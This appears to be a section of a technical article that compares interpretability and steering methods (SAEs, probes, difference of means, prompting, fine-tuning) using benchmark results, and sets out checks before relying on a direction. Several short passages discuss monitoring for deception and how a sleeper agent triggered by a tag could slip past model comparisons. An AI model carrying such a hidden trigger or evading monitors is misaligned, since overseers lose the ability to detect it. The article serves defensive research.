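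| | Bits stored | Prior repair | Decoding loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that holds all the facts | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Prompt with room for a third of them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tune that retains two thirds | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

The prompt is better while the whole dataset fits in the context window, even though the model makes poorer use of the information in a prompt. A fine-tune could then beat the prompt by at most 1 bit, the amount lost in decoding, because the prompt leaves out none of the data. Once the dataset outgrows the window, the fine-tune is better.

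Chlon and Huang found that the amount of data had a similar effect in a task outside language, predicting the air pressure around aerofoils. With 128 example designs, a model trained on them always beat one that read them as context. With 32 designs, the model that read them as context did better in two of three runs.

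## Which technique suits which purpose?

The choice between prompting and fine-tuning depends on the task, as does the choice among methods that find directions in a model's activations. An SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but simpler methods are usually better for detecting or steering a concept that already has a name. The table lists a suggested starting point for each of five purposes. Its fourth column gives a control that helps show whether an effect comes from the supposed source.

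| Purpose | Technique | Data it needs | Control for the source | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering unknown concepts | SAE | A large and varied body of text, without labels | The same kind of SAE fitted to an untrained copy of the model | The untrained copy gives equally good latents, or removing a latent changes nothing |
| Detecting a known concept | Difference of means or a linear probe | Dozens of texts with the concept and dozens without it | A classifier that sees only the words | The word classifier does as well, or the readings change with the wording |
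| Steering behaviour | A prompt first, then fine-tuning or a steering vector | A written instruction, or contrasting examples | A vector made from the same examples with shuffled labels | The shuffled vector works as well, or the answers lose fluency and relevance |
| Finding what fine-tuning changed | Average activation differences, then a crosscoder | Both models and one set of texts to run through them | The same comparison with a model fine-tuned on something unrelated | A supposedly new latent also explains the original model's activations |
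| Studying what a prompt has set up | Comparison of activations across prompts | Many prompts that arrange the same words in different random ways | The same weights and words with a new random arrangement | The activations keep one arrangement whatever the prompt declares |

### Discovering concepts

SAEs suit discovery because they need no labelled examples. Benchmarks of detection and steering start from a list of named concepts, so a poor score on them doesn't count against SAEs as a tool for discovery.

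The main risk in discovery is assuming that the model lacks whatever the search didn't find. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 latents most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. But latents with harmless descriptions could still contribute to deception, and so could anything the SAE failed to capture. Barez and colleagues recommend stating what share of the features or computations an analysis covered, and testing the model's behaviour as well.

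### Detecting a known concept

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 answers that expressed it, and the Gemma model's ordinary answers to other instructions served as 72 examples without it. The test texts included hard cases, such as texts that used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

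The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so a fluent answer about the concept earns nothing if it ignores the instruction. The table shows averages over two layers of each model.

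| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes small additions to the weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
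| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts, without any activations | 0.914 | Not tested |

Difference of means, the simplest of the three techniques, was as good at detection as the linear probe and ReFT-r1, within the margin of error. The SAEs did badly when Wu and colleagues chose latents by their descriptions, but much better when they used the labelled examples to choose them. So the SAEs usually contained a latent that tracked the concept, but the description pointed to the wrong one. However, anyone who has labelled examples could just as well compute a difference of means from them.

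A classifier using only word counts, with no access to activations, scored 0.914, so most of these concepts can be detected from a text's wording. The ranking may not hold for properties that the wording doesn't reveal, such as whether a model is lying.

Detection is also harder when the concept is rare, as it usually is in monitoring. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 texts contain the concept, and a detector flags 90% of them and 5% of the others. It then raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Wu and colleagues added texts without the concept until about 1% of the texts contained it, and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the score fell from 0.918 to 0.711 for difference of means and from 0.765 to 0.281 for SAE latents.

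### Steering behaviour

A method can be good at detection but bad at steering. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any method but had almost no success at steering. It is trained only to find a direction that separates the two sets of texts, and adding that direction doesn't necessarily make the model write about the concept.

*PoolBench* (2026), which compares 19 ways of combining the activations of a text's tokens into one vector, shows the same gap between detection and steering. Two methods that give more weight to the most salient tokens came second and third for detection, but their vectors barely steered the model or steered it in the wrong direction. Weighting all tokens equally produced steadier steering. Detection and steering results don't always diverge, though. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an AI agent wrote 25 minimal-pair sentences for each of ten concepts,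 and the difference-of-means vectors computed from them ranked the same against the alternative for steering as for detection.

Prompting was the best way to steer in AxBench, and its lead was larger in the larger model. It scored about 0.7 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.07 in Gemma-2-9B, while difference of means scored about 0.24 in both. This is unsurprising, because developers train chat models to follow instructions but not to respond sensibly to a vector added in the middle of their computation. *PoolBench* also found that a few examples in the prompt worked at least as well as any activation direction for some difficult grammatical concepts. The directions for those concepts were close to random.

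Steering with a vector still has some advantages over prompting. You can adjust the vector's strength continuously, which is hard to do by rewording a prompt. Steering can also test a claim about a representation. A prompt may change many directions at once, so its success doesn't show which one mattered.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Several groups have argued that the AxBench results understate what SAEs can do. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which track patterns in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. When they strongly amplified a Gemma-2-2B latent that was active on the word "primary", the model repeated "school" as if continuing from that word. Amplifying another latent produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, even though that latent was not especially active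 on words for hair. Judging the two latents by the texts that activate them would have favoured the first, which was worse for steering.

To find output features, they work out which tokens a latent's direction promotes most, then amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". The output score is high if those tokens become much more likely. Computing the score takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. High scores were rare in early layers and common in late ones, and few latents scored highly as both input and output features.

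On the AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, a factor of 1.9, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a factor of 1.2. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered results with the original benchmark's scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their unfiltered scores were already much higher than the benchmark's, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the language model's ratings are unstable.

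The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the averages for the other methods cover all 500 concepts. Someone who needs to steer towards one particular concept may find that no suitable latent passes. The result shows that some SAE latents steer well and a quick test can find them.

Better labels also help with steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced latent descriptions written by a language model with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they matched a latent to the tag "baseball" if it was active mostly in posts with that tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per site and used them to steer Gemma-2-9B. For several sites, the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

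Prompting remained better, and it also improved with the simpler labels. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. Much of the gain must therefore have come from another part of the procedure, probably the labels. But here too the procedure selects concepts that the SAE represents well. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and see its main value in research, where it can confirm that a label is right. A tag might match a latent only because of some peculiarity of the posts, but that explanation is much less likely if amplifying the latent makes the model write about baseball.

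### Is an interpretable latent a useful one?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, studied this question across whole dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured how well a language model could predict the latents' activity from their descriptions, and how well the latents steered. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, where 50% would mean no relation.

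The relation depended on sparsity. It was strongest among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token (0.54). Among those with about 520 or 820, it was slightly negative, though not clearly different from zero. A researcher choosing between two very sparse SAEs can therefore get limited guidance from interpretability scores.

Wang and colleagues propose another way to select latents for steering. They amplify each latent and measure how much this concentrates the model's next-token probabilities on a few tokens or spreads them out. Latents that cause a large change in either direction are candidates. The table shows the average steering scores.

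| Selection of latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| By output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| By change in concentration | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

After this selection, an SAE's interpretability no longer predicted how much it had gained from the selection (correlation −0.07). Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the most effective latents. The evidence doesn't support a claim this strong, because they measured percentage gain, and an SAE that steered well from the start had less room to improve. The result doesn't show that latents with clear descriptions steer worse than others.

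### Side effects and other languages

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader comparison of 23 methods. It measured how strongly the concept appeared in the answers, along with eleven possible side effects, including losses in fluency, knowledge, mathematics and resistance to harmful requests. In both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, every activation steering method that made the concept appear more strongly than prompting did also had worse side effects on average.

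A-PSR comes closest to an exception. It adds learned directions in every layer and adjusts their strength for each token. In Gemma-2-9B, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2 but worsened the eleven other measures by an average of 12% of their range. Methods that learn their interventions generally did better than those that only compute a direction from activations, such as difference of means.

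Yang and colleagues also tested whether steering fitted in English still worked on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The results below cover four of the methods in Gemma-2-2B. Relevance is a rating from 0 to 2 for whether the answer addresses the instruction.

| Method | Gain in concept rating, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Share of overall gain kept in other languages |
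|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

Difference of means raised the concept rating by almost the same amount in the other languages (0.31), but the answers became much less relevant and less fluent. Someone who checked only for the concept would have thought the vector transferred perfectly. The main advantage of difference of means is that it needs little data. It kept a relatively large part of its effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR and LoRA needed many more.

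SAE latents improved the overall score by less than 0.1 in this model. But Yang and colleagues chose the latents by their association with the concept or by how well they detected it, so the study doesn't test the selection methods that Arad and colleagues and Wang and colleagues propose. The comparison with prompting also depends on how much weight each side effect gets, and both models date from 2024. The ranking of methods differs between measures, so a developer who cares about only one kind of side effect should look at the measure for it.

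### Separating the weights from the prompt

Running two models with and without the same prompt measures the effects of fine-tuning and of the prompt. It also shows whether the prompt's effect depends on the weights.

Suppose researchers have a direction for flattery and want to know how fine-tuning on customer service conversations affected it. They run the base model (before this fine-tuning) and the fine-tuned model on the same questions, with and without a prompt that asks for flattering answers. The figures for the direction's average activity are invented.

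| | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Effect of the weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | |

Without the prompt, activity along the direction rose by 0.9, from 0.2 in the base model to 1.1 in the fine-tuned model. The questions were the same, so the researchers can attribute the rise to fine-tuning. They can't conclude that fine-tuning created the direction, because the base model already reached 1.4 along it when prompted.

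In the base model, the prompt raised the activity by 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, so it could activate the direction before any fine-tuning on customer service. This doesn't show that the base model had stored a concept of flattery, since the direction might respond to the wording of the instruction.

The interaction measures how far the two effects depart from simply adding up:

1.5 − 1.4 − 1.1 + 0.2 = −0.8

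If the effects of fine-tuning and the prompt had added up, the fine-tuned model with the prompt would have reached 2.3, but it reached only 1.5. The prompt had a smaller effect after fine-tuning, as one would expect if both move activations the same way along one direction. But the fine-tuned model might also respond less to instructions of any kind, which the researchers could test with an unrelated instruction. Or 1.5 might be close to the highest value that activations reach along the direction, which they could test with text full of extreme flattery.

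Because fine-tuning and the prompt interact, fine-tuning's share of the total rise from 0.2 to 1.5 depends on which comes first. Fine-tuning adds 0.9 of the 1.3 (69%) if it comes first, but only 0.1 (8%) if it comes after the prompt.

A positive interaction would need a different explanation. Suppose the activity were 0.2 in both models without the prompt, but 0.3 in the base model and 1.5 in the fine-tuned model with it. The effect of the weights without the prompt would be zero, the effect of the prompt in the base model would be 0.1, and the interaction would be 1.2. A sleeper agent that responds to a tag could produce this pattern, and comparing the two models only on text without the tag would not reveal it.

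All of this assumes that the direction means the same thing in both models. Barez and colleagues point out that feature directions drift during training, which can make an old feature look new when researchers compare models. A sensible check would be to add the direction to each model and compare how the answers change.

### Checks before relying on a direction

Before using a direction to monitor or control a model, a researcher should run at least four checks. The first is a comparison with an untrained baseline. For a probe or a difference of means, the researcher repeats the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. If the result is nearly as good, the direction may only reflect which words the text contains, as with the SAEs that gave readable latents for untrained models.

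The direction should also work with several prompt wordings. The researcher can compute it from some wordings and test it on others, preferably in another format or language. Varying the examples also helps. Yang and colleagues fitted each method to five different sets of 24 examples and measured how much its effect varied. If the effect depends heavily on the choice of examples, the direction probably contains much of their particular content.

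The third check is to test the direction in long contexts. The factuality probe worked well on short prompts, but its readings reversed during some conversations, so the test should include conversations as long as the ones users have. In some, the model should play a role with false beliefs. The researcher should take readings at several points and compare them with known answers.

The last check is a causal test, in which the researcher adds the direction, removes it and observes the model's behaviour. As a control, Yang and colleagues computed a difference of means after assigning the examples to the two groups at random. The resulting vector also disturbs the model, so the concept's direction must have a larger effect than this vector to count as evidence. The test should cover many different prompts, because removing the same latent can affect the output differently in each.

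Even a successful causal test doesn't reveal the whole mechanism, since an intervention can change several features at once or work through a path the model doesn't normally use. The result also applies only to the conditions tested. A steering vector that stops working in deployment raises no error, so Barez and colleagues recommend continuously tracking its performance on live data.
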